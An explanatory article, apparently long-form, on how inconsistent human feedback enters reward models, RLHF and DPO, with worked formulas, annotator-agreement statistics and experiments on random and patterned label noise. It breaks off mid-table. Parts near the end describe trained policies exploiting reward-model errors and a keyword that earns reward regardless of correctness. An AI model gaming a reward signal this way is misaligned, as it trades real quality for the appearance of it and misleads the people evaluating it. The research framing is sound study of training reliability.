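# Can Inconsistent Human Feedback Put Systematic Bias into a Trained Model?

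## How human labels become model weights

Much of what an AI model learns after its first training on raw text comes from human judgments. People called annotators sort examples into categories, write sample answers, or pick the better of two chatbot responses. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its outputs fit these judgments more closely. Annotators often disagree, and one person may judge the same item differently a few days later. Sometimes this inconsistency only slows learning. In other cases it may give the model a systematic bias, a consistent skew in its outputs across many inputs, such as a preference for long answers or harsher treatment of one group of people.

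Developers also train models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. But human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*.

### One pair, three annotators

MultiPref, a public dataset, contains about 10,000 preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one an annotator chose. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the second explains in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this pair in *Diverging Preferences* to illustrate disagreement about length, the most common cause of split judgments they found.

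Suppose three annotators compare a long response with a shorter one. The first finds the long response more useful. The second thinks it makes a simple answer hard to find. The third hesitates and picks the long one by a small margin. Many teams would record only the majority choice, "long response wins", which leaves out the second annotator's objection and the third's hesitation.

Labels also depend on how the question is asked. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), one group of people rated responses on a scale of 1 to 7, and another group compared the same responses in pairs. The two methods gave different results for 58% of the comparisons.

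### From a label to a weight

Training turns a label into a number called the loss, which is high when the model's prediction fits the label badly. In the simplest version, supervised labelling, an annotator marks a comment as toxic, the model gives that label a probability p, and the loss is −log p, which is close to zero if p is near 1 and very large if p is near 0. The algorithm then computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This calculation is the same whether the annotator chose the label carefully or by mistake.

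A preference label compares two things, so the procedure needs one more piece. This is the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single score. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the results of paired comparisons:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, r(x, A) is the score of response A, and P(A ≻ B | x) is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. The formula assumes that this probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the annotator prefers A 50% of the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, this rises to about 88%.

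If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)). Each gradient step raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 1 − P(A ≻ B | x), the probability the reward model had given to B being preferred. The scores therefore barely change when the label matches a confident prediction but change a lot when it contradicts one, whether the annotator spotted a real flaw or clicked the wrong button.

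A toy reward model with a single weight, w, shows how the push changes a weight. The model scores a response by multiplying w by the response's length in hundreds of words. At w = 0, both necklace responses score 0, so the predicted probability and the push are both 0.5. The responses differ in length by 303 words, or 3.03 in the model's units. With a step size of 0.1, a vote for the long response raises w by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3.03, or about 0.15, and a vote for the short one lowers it by the same amount. Applied together at w = 0, two votes for the long response and one for the short one leave w at about 0.15.

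That weight applies to every prompt. On a question about tax law, a response 200 words longer than another scores 0.30 higher, and the toy model predicts that people will prefer it 57% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. Real reward models can have billions of weights and learn their own features from the text, but different prompts still share the same weights.

The choice between recording all three votes and recording only the majority also affects the score gap the model learns. If training uses all three votes, their updates balance when the model gives the long response a two-thirds chance of being preferred, which is a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. If training uses only the majority label, every update from this pair widens the gap, which grows until other pairs or the end of training stop it.

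### From scores to a trained policy

The reward model scores responses written by another model, called the policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to write responses that score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the usual three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on those pairs. Finally, the policy wrote responses to more prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm changed the policy's weights to raise the scores.

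Pushed too far, this last step can produce odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result, which is that the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty has an exact formula:

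π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In this formula, y is a response, π(y | x) is the probability that the trained policy gives that response to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is its probability under the reference policy. The score r(x, y) comes from the reward model. Beta (β) is the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the policy move far from the reference policy. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

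For any two responses, then, training multiplies the reference policy's odds by exp((r(x, A) − r(x, B))/β). Take the necklace pair with its score gap of ln 2, and suppose the reference policy was equally likely to give either response. With β = 1 the trained policy favours the long one by 2 to 1, just as the annotators did. With β = 0.1 it favours the long one by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. A split among three people has become a near certainty in the model, and nobody made a mistake anywhere. (Practical training only approximates this optimum.)

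Rafailov and colleagues then used the formula to skip the reward model. Solved for the reward, it reads r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). When this goes into the Bradley–Terry model the Z terms cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

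This method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Each step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the policy's implied scores conflict more with the label. At the start of training, π equals π₀ and both logarithms are zero, so the same factor of one half scales the step for every label, including mistaken ones.

### Measuring inconsistency

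The three annotators above show disagreement, which means different people label the same item differently. Self-inconsistency means one person gives different labels to the same or an equivalent item. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and picked the same side 68% of the time. Teams can detect self-inconsistency only if they ask someone to label an item twice, which they rarely do. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers included such a check.

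For disagreement, the obvious measure is the share of items on which two people agree. But two people who nearly always choose the longer response will agree often even if they never read a word. Kappa (κ) corrects for this. Here are two imaginary annotators who judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Second picks long | Second picks short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picks long | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First picks short | 15 | 25 | 40 |
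| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 pairs. Each of them picks the long response 60% of the time, though, so two people choosing at random with those habits would both pick "long" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and both pick "short" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. That makes 52% by chance alone, and kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to 100% the annotators cover:

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.38

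A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. Because kappa corrects for chance, it can be near 0 even when annotators agree on almost everything. In one check of the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how assistants use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgments. Nearly all their answers fell in one category, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77% and kappa was −0.010.

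### How often annotators agree

Guessing between two responses gives 50% agreement, and labelers for the older preference datasets agreed moderately more often than that. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, with rates from about 65% to 85% depending on the difficulty of the comparison and the skill of the labeler. The InstructGPT contractors reached 72.6%, and a separate group who had produced no training data reached 77.3%. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports only about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. Roughly 20 of those crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data, so a few people's habits could have a large effect on it.

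Recent figures look similar, even with better-qualified annotators. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time (kappa 0.428). All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, so majority voting discarded a dissenting label on the rest. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348).

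A dataset's labels also depend on its annotator pool, the full set of people whose labels enter one training set. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzes MultiPref, in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair on a five-point scale. The two experts gave different answers 50.1% of the time, though five options leave more room to differ than two. On pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

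Annotators can disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences, and an agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two. Suppose every pair had one correct answer, and each annotator independently recorded the opposite with probability e, the flip rate. Two annotators would both be right or both be wrong, and therefore agree, with probability (1 − e)² + e². The 71.4% agreement that Lv and colleagues measured would then imply a flip rate of about 17%. The same agreement rate would appear if nobody made mistakes and, on every pair, 83% of people sincerely preferred one response and 17% the other. Training should recover the correct answers if the disagreement comes from errors, but there is no single correct answer to recover if it comes from sincere preferences.

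### Why annotators differ

Labelers often lack information. Nobody judging the necklace responses knows who will receive the necklace. Another prompt in the data that Zhang and colleagues studied reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One response was written as a server introducing itself, and the other displayed a command prompt. Both are fair readings. Underspecified prompts like this contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements the researchers examined.

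Some labels are mistakes caused by fatigue or careless reading. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic's dataset with the scores of eight strong reward models, then had three new annotators judge 160 samples and explain their choices. Such mistakes accounted for 64% of cases where the original label contradicted all eight models and the new annotators also sided against it, but 2% of cases where the three annotators could not agree among themselves. The samples are small, but the difference is large. A label that looks wrong to everyone is probably a mistake, while a split vote usually has some other cause.

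Differing standards were the main cause of disagreement in that study. In 37% of the low-agreement cases, the annotators set different thresholds for what was good enough, and in 29% they used different criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Instructions often don't specify which meaning to use. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many teams deliberately avoid telling expert annotators which factors to consider, and expect the reward model to learn the criteria from the annotators' choices.

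More specific questions seem to improve agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of legal preference pairs with a written scoring guide, reports agreement of around 80% on a 5% sample, but its pairs often compare a strong model's response with a weaker model's, which may make them easier to judge.

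Clearer instructions cannot settle a real difference of values. In one MultiPref example, the prompt asks about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea and the other offers suggestions. Annotators can understand both responses and still disagree about which is better. Harvey and colleagues argue that each source of disagreement needs its own remedy: retraining or feedback for annotators who ignore the instructions, and better instructions where they are ambiguous.

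### Noise and three kinds of bias

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish noise from bias in human judgment. Noise is unwanted variability in judgments of the same problem. At one insurance company, the premiums underwriters set for the same fictional customers typically differed by 55%, about five times what most people expected. Bias is error that points in one direction on average. The mean squared error of a set of judgments equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which is the noise. Averaging n independent judgments divides the variance by n but doesn't change the bias.

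If a response deserves a 5, scores of 3, 4, 6 and 7 are noisy but average out to the right answer. Four scores of 6 agree perfectly but are biased by one point. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way.

In model training, however, most of the averaging takes place across different items. In the toy model, a slip on the necklace pair and a slip on the tax pair both affect the same weight, w. If slips favour short responses as often as long ones, their effects on w tend to cancel. This is random noise, meaning label errors that do not depend on the item's content, the group it concerns or the time of labelling. If tired annotators mistakenly reject short responses more often than long ones, the effects add up. This is patterned noise, whose rate or direction depends on something the model can detect in the item. *Beyond Consensus*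 (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, makes a similar distinction and treats only systematic variation as structure that a model can learn. In a shared leaning, by contrast, most annotators prefer some feature unrelated to quality, such as length, and may hardly disagree at all.

The word "bias" is also ambiguous, since people use it for three things. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average. A reward model is biased in this sense if it gives the long necklace response an 80% chance of being preferred when two-thirds of people prefer it, and would do so again with new annotators. Machine learning researchers also call a model biased when its outputs lean towards a feature, such as length or formatting. In public debate, bias usually means unequal treatment of groups, as when a moderation filter deletes one group's harmless posts more often than another's.

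A reward model may estimate its annotators' preferences perfectly and favor longer responses because they do, and that preference may harm no group. Accuracy also doesn't determine what the outputs should look like. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) can adjust a policy to reach statistical parity, where half of its responses carry some marker such as a woman's name in the signature, but it describes the choice of target as a normative decision that the labels do not determine. Evidence of biased labels therefore does not by itself show that a trained model changed, nor does a change in the model show that anyone was treated unequally.

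### Four views of what inconsistency does

Researchers disagree about which of these mechanisms matters most, and their positions fall into four broad views.

- Inconsistent labels average out: errors with no common direction cancel over many examples, so they cost data and time but leave no lasting lean.
- Inconsistency follows patterns a model can learn: annotators err more often, or in a particular direction, on items with recognisable features, and training writes that pattern into the weights.
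- Combining people who disagree favours one side: even when every label is sincere, a majority vote or a single reward score has to settle the dispute, and the method of combining decides whose preferences the model follows.
- The bias comes from what annotators share or from the starting model: the lean stems from preferences that most annotators hold in common, or from tendencies the model had before any feedback, and inconsistency has little to do with it.

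## The view that inconsistent labels average out

The simplest view is that annotators' errors cancel out as labels accumulate, much as the average of many noisy thermometer readings approaches the true temperature. On this view, a team with careless annotators needs more labels to get the same model, but carelessness alone shouldn't make the model favour long answers or treat one group more harshly than another.

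The mathematics supports this view if the errors are random noise. Experiments with language models mostly support it too, but nearly all of them measure the trained model's quality, not whether it is biased in a particular direction.

### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped when it is recorded. An annotator prefers A and has the label recorded correctly 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. An annotator prefers B but has the label flipped to A 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The dataset therefore shows a 68% preference for A.

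In general, if p is the true share and r is the flip rate (not to be confused with the reward score r(x, A)), then:

recorded share = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

recorded share − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½)

A's lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18. As long as r is below one half, the factor 1 − 2r is positive, so random flips cannot change which response leads. They also preserve ties, so they won't create an apparent preference about length if annotators have none. If most annotators do favour long responses, the flips weaken that preference along with all the others.

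In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that a reward model and a DPO policy trained on such labels both fit the recorded share instead of the true one at the optimum. In the example, the score gap between A and B drops from ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. They call this distortion a systematic bias, which is correct in the statistical sense because more labels of the same kind don't remove it. But it pulls every preference towards indifference and doesn't favour long or short responses.

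Label flips shrink the score gap proportionally more when the preference is strong. With 20% flips, no recorded share can exceed 80%, so no score gap can exceed 1.39. For a 99% preference, such as people might have for a safe answer over a dangerous one, the gap falls by 71%, from 4.60 to 1.35, while the gap for the 80% preference falls by 46%. A reward model trained on these labels will understate how much worse a terrible answer is than a mediocre one.

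For many purposes the order of the scores matters more than their size. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model ranks all responses correctly, the best policy for its scores earns more true reward on average than the reference policy. When the penalty is weak, much of the shrinkage also has little effect on what users see. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the odds in favour of A are about a million to one with clean labels and about 1,900 to one with 20% of labels flipped, so users would hardly ever see B in either case.

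### How many more labels a team needs

If each label is flipped with probability r, the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2r, and a smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. To make it as easy to distinguish as before, the standard error must shrink by the same factor. Near an even split, the average of n labels has a standard error of about 1/(2√n), so about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels are needed.

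If people prefer one response 55% of the time, a team needs about 400 clean labels for the lead over 50% to be twice its standard error. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the recorded preference falls to 52%, and the team needs about 2,500.

| Flip rate | An 80% preference appears as | Share of the lead that remains | Labels needed, relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 100% | 1 |
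| 10% | 74% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 68% | 60% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 62% | 40% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 56% | 20% | 25 |
| 45% | 53% | 10% | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | no number is enough |

The last column is an approximation for close preferences. For an 80% preference, flipping 30% of the labels raises the number needed about ninefold, because clean labels on such a pair vary little. The labels do not all have to be for the same pair, since errors on different pairs can also cancel when training on those pairs changes the same weights.

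The effect of flipped labels grows slowly until about 20% of labels are flipped, and then very steeply. Two experiments that follow the same rule can therefore give opposite impressions if one stops at 20% and the other goes to 45%.

### When the argument holds

The derivation assumes that the chance of a flip has nothing to do with the content of the responses, which rules out patterned noise.

The view that inconsistent labels average out also depends on flips being equally likely in both directions. For preference pairs this is less restrictive than it sounds, because swapping the two responses also swaps the label. Nishimori and colleagues give an example in which the first response is better in 80% of pairs. Annotators make no mistakes on those pairs but get half of the remaining 20% wrong. The effect on training is the same as a flip rate of 10% in both directions. A team can shuffle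 the order of the responses to balance errors tied to position, but this doesn't balance errors that favour a property of the response itself.

The flip rate must also stay below one half. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it they are wrong more often than right.

Finally, there must be enough data, and the model must not memorize the errors. Wang and colleagues point out that mislabelled pairs often produce the largest gradient steps. A large network that sees the same pairs many times can fit each wrong label individually, and the errors then no longer cancel. Nishimori and colleagues show this with a model trained on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to identify the larger digit. After a hundred passes through the data, training with the standard loss gave 89.8% accuracy with no added flips and 58.3% with 40% of labels flipped. A loss that limits the influence of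 any one label gave 70.8% at the same flip rate, so the labels still held information that standard training had failed to extract.

Researchers established much of this before today's chatbots existed. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) proved that a classifier can learn from randomly flipped labels, even if the two classes have different flip rates, as long as the rates add up to less than one and the loss function accounts for them. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick et al., 2017), a neural network identified more than 90% of test digits after training on 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. With ten possible digits, images of each digit would have about 11 correct labels for every 10 of any particular wrong label. That small lead was enough, but the network needed a much larger dataset.

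### Flipped preference labels in language models

The most direct tests train a model on an existing preference dataset after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a randomly selected share of the pairs. Nishimori and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They drew 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH) and 20,000 from UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels based on GPT-4's scores, and trained for one pass through the data with DPO. They then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses.

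*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a similar test of DPO on HH with Pythia-2.8B, but measures how often the trained model's implied score is higher for the response that annotators chose. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of accuracy measure for a separate reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B.

| Measure | No added flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
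|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on HH (Nishimori and colleagues) | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Win rate on UltraFeedback (Nishimori and colleagues) | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| DPO accuracy on HH (*Learning Where It Matters*) | 63.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Reward model accuracy on HH (Zhang and colleagues) | 68.1% | 66.5% | not tested | 60.0% |

The losses are modest given that flipping 40% of the labels removes four-fifths of every lead in the recorded preferences. But some of the 79.6% win rate probably comes from earlier training, because the Llama model could already follow instructions and the researchers had trained it to imitate the chosen responses before applying DPO. Accuracy started much closer to the 50% expected from guessing, so the drop from 63.3% to 57.0% erased nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

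The pattern also depends heavily on the flips being random. In *Learning Where It Matters*, flipping 10% of labels at random left accuracy at 62.3%, but flipping 10% based on response length cut it to 51.7%.

In an earlier paper, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested flip rates closer to 50%. They used a large reward model as the source of correct labels, so they knew exactly which labels were wrong. They trained a much smaller model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts or answer questions, and had the same large model judge the results. Below 30% flips, each additional 10 percentage points of flipped labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained model still beat the model it started from more than half of the time, but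 at 50% it no longer did. The formula predicts this acceleration, since going from 40% to 45% flips quadruples the number of labels needed, and the experiment provided no extra ones.

Gao and colleagues also tested errors that were more common when two responses were close in quality, which is probably more realistic than a uniform flip rate. At the same overall error rate, these errors did about as much damage as uniform ones. So errors can depend on how hard a comparison is without doing extra harm, at least when they don't favour one kind of response.

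More training can make up for some of the damage from noisy labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO models with one trained for two passes on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. Models trained for two passes on noisy labels had win rates of 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% at three rising levels of noise, while a model trained for one pass on clean labels had a win rate of 37.8%. At the two lower noise levels, two passes through noisy labels produced a better model than one pass through clean labels.

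### Flipped rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers can control the error rate of these checks precisely, although the checks don't involve annotators comparing responses. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative withholds the reward from a right one.

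Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze a common training method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If b is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes over time as follows:

db/dt = −η (J/s) b²(1 − b)²

Here η is the learning rate, s is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards, and J is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. If both kinds of error have the same rate r, J equals 1 − 2r, the factor by which flipped labels shrink a preference. When J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear, and noise affects only how long that takes. When J is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and when it is negative, wrong answers increase until they dominate. The researchers saw the same change at J = 0 when they trained a small Qwen model to write Python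 code.

Real training runs end after a limited number of steps, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists the scores from those coding experiments. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the whole literature that random errors mostly slow learning, but that they also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the policy close to its reference.

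The best-known result in favour of the averaging view is in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, giving every wrong answer 1 and every right answer 0. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. Training collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions.

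If the model also started at 5% accuracy on the training questions, about 93% of the answers rewarded early on were wrong. It could still learn because a right answer earned a reward 60% of the time and a wrong one only 40%. The model also had little opportunity to memorize the flips, since the 150 plotted training steps cover at most about a third of the 57,000 questions.

But the result is weaker evidence for averaging than it first appears. When Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "first, I need to", accuracy still peaked at 70.21%. The model evidently had most of the necessary mathematical ability before training, and even a crude reward could bring it out. The test problems may also have been familiar, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 models had probably seen MATH-500 during earlier training. On newly generated arithmetic problems,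 a related Qwen model improved substantially with correct rewards but gained little or nothing from random or incorrect ones.

### Why some results look much worse

In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, random flips did far more damage. They swapped the labels on 30% of preference pairs, trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and used its scores to train a policy. That policy had a win rate of 48.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, compared with 74.3% for a policy trained with the original labels. Yet when they trained a policy directly with DPO, flipping 20% of the labels lowered its win rate only from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness.

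The difference in flip rates explains part of this, but the reward model probably matters too. Once trained, it gives a response the same score every time, so a random error in the labels can become a fixed error in the scores. The policy then produces new responses, and training reinforces any that score too highly. In this experiment, the policy trained on the noisy reward model moved further from its reference than the other policy did, and its quality, measured by an independent reward model, declined late in training. DPO does not send new responses to a reward model, so these errors cannot grow in the same way. The MATH-500 figures of 72.02% and 75.85% are the highest scores during training, so they would not reflect a later decline.

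Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 20% to 30% of the preferences in Anthropic's data are already noisy. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and researchers flip 30% of all labels at random, this corrects some wrong labels, but the overall error rate still rises to 40%. In Gao and colleagues' setup, the original labels were correct by definition, so the same flip rate produces an error rate of exactly 30%.

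The error rate only partly determines how much accuracy a reward model loses. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on a general benchmark after flipping 40% of the labels in each training dataset. With Anthropic's data, accuracy fell by about 2 points, from 66.5% to 64.4%. With Skywork-Reward, a smaller and more carefully selected dataset, it fell by about 23 points, from 83.9% to 60.6%.

The starting model can matter even more. When Lv and colleagues repeated their mathematics experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell to zero at 30% flips, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that rate. They attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly concludes, from a wider set of tasks, that models tolerate bad rewards when they are already suited to the task. This limits the averaging view because the formula describes the labels, but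 a model that rarely produces a right answer may deteriorate before the weak signal accumulates.

Experimenters also disagree about how to add the flips. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all answers to a question because they believed flipping individual answers would only slow training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of code generation that found flipping individual answers did more harm. Flipping 10% of them lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups of answers lowered scores by less than 2. The two studies used different tasks and training algorithms, so it isn't clear which way of adding noise is generally worse.

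In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) object to treating label errors as random flips. They argue that in practice a wrong answer key gives the same wrong answer every time the question comes up, and that some questions are much more likely than others to have a wrong key. When they replaced correct answers with wrong ones generated by a Qwen model, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the answers wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. They also checked 600 database questions with human-written answers and found errors in 62%. Training on the originals gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected versions. Some models tolerate such errors better than others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used each model's own most common mistake as the false answer,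 and found that Qwen models still improved on new problems, while Llama models tended to learn the mistakes.

### Lower quality or a lean in one direction

The main results in all these experiments are win rates, which measure how often a judge preferred the model's responses, and mathematics scores, which measure how often its answers were right. Neither shows whether the mistakes tend in the same direction. The distance that Zhang and colleagues measured between each policy and its reference doesn't show this either, because it has no direction. Zhu and Kang did observe a directional change, as responses became 5% to 24% shorter with more noise, but their noise consisted of wrong answers that a model had produced, not random flips.

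Random flips can still leave an accidental bias in a single model. Suppose annotators have no preference about length, and the toy reward model learns from 100 pairs whose responses differ by 303 words. The length weight averages zero across training runs, but in any one run it will typically be about 0.07 above or below zero. With 10,000 pairs, the typical error falls to about 0.007. Flips hardly change the size of these errors, but they shrink the real preferences the model learns. At 30% flips, an accidental bias is therefore about two and a half times as large relative to the effect of genuine differences in quality as it would be without flips.

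The model's lean toward long or short answers might reverse if a developer collected new labels and trained again. In Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's terms, the lean is noise rather than bias, although people who use only that one model would notice a consistent preference. To tell noise from bias, researchers would have to train several models on independently flipped labels and check whether their outputs all shift in the same direction.

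## The view that inconsistency follows patterns a model can learn

The averaging argument fails if mistakes depend on the item being labelled, and people who hold the second view think mistakes usually do. Annotators make more mistakes on long, technical or unfamiliar material, and those mistakes may lean in one direction. Training cannot separate such mistakes from the task itself.

The mathematics behind this view is sound, and researchers have confirmed it by deliberately introducing errors. There is weaker evidence that real annotators produce such patterns and that trained models learn them.

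### How a pattern of mistakes becomes a rule

Suppose annotators mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They are reliable on short answers, but on long technical ones they lose the thread, and if nothing looks obviously wrong they click "acceptable". For answers with visible features x, let p(x) be the share that a careful expert would accept. Let a(x) be the chance that an annotator accepts an answer the expert would reject, and b(x) the chance of the opposite mistake. Then:

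recorded share(x) = (1 − b(x)) p(x) + a(x) (1 − p(x))

If a and b both equal the same constant, this is the formula for random flips. Here they depend on x. A classifier trained on these labels learns the recorded share and accepts an answer when that share is above one half. Solving for p gives the point at which it starts to accept:

boundary = (½ − a)/(1 − a − b)

| | Short answers | Long technical answers |
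|---|---|---|
| Annotator accepts a bad answer (a) | 5% | 40% |
| Annotator rejects a good answer (b) | 5% | 5% |
| Recorded share when experts would accept 30% | 32% | 56.5% |
| Model accepts once experts would accept more than | 50% | 18% |
| Annotator gives a bad answer two different labels on two readings | 9.5% | 48% |

More data doesn't help, because it only makes the boundary settle more firmly at 18%. For long answers of a kind that experts would accept only 30% of the time, a majority of 100 labels will be "acceptable" about nine times out of ten, and a majority of 1,000 labels will be "acceptable" virtually every time. If annotators accepted more than half of the bad long answers, the model would accept every long answer.

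This is hard to detect from the overall error rate. If long and short answers are equally common, and experts would accept half of each, about 14% of all labels are wrong. Flipping the same share of labels at random would not move the boundary.

In this example inconsistency and bias have the same cause, so a team that asked annotators to label items twice would notice the problem. But the contradictions themselves don't move the boundary. Annotators who accepted every bad long answer would never contradict themselves on those answers, yet they would move the boundary further.

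The same thing happens with preference pairs. Suppose people have no real preference about length, but annotators who should choose the shorter response mistakenly pick the longer one 20% of the time and never make the opposite mistake. The longer response then wins 60% of comparisons. For responses 303 words apart, like the necklace pair, the toy reward model learns a score gap of ln 1.5, or 0.41, which is a weight of about 0.13 per hundred words. Unlike the length weight that arose by chance, this one doesn't shrink as the data grows. With a weak penalty of β = 0.1, the trained policy would favour the longer response by about 58 to 1.

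### A keyword that earns the reward

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared random errors with patterned ones in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The errors came from an automatic checker they had altered, not from people. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. These sums have definite answers, so the researchers could measure true accuracy while the models trained on faulty rewards.

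The table gives the percentage of new sums that each model got right on a single try. Before training, Qwen got 20.6% right and OLMo 16.2%.

| Error in the checker during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
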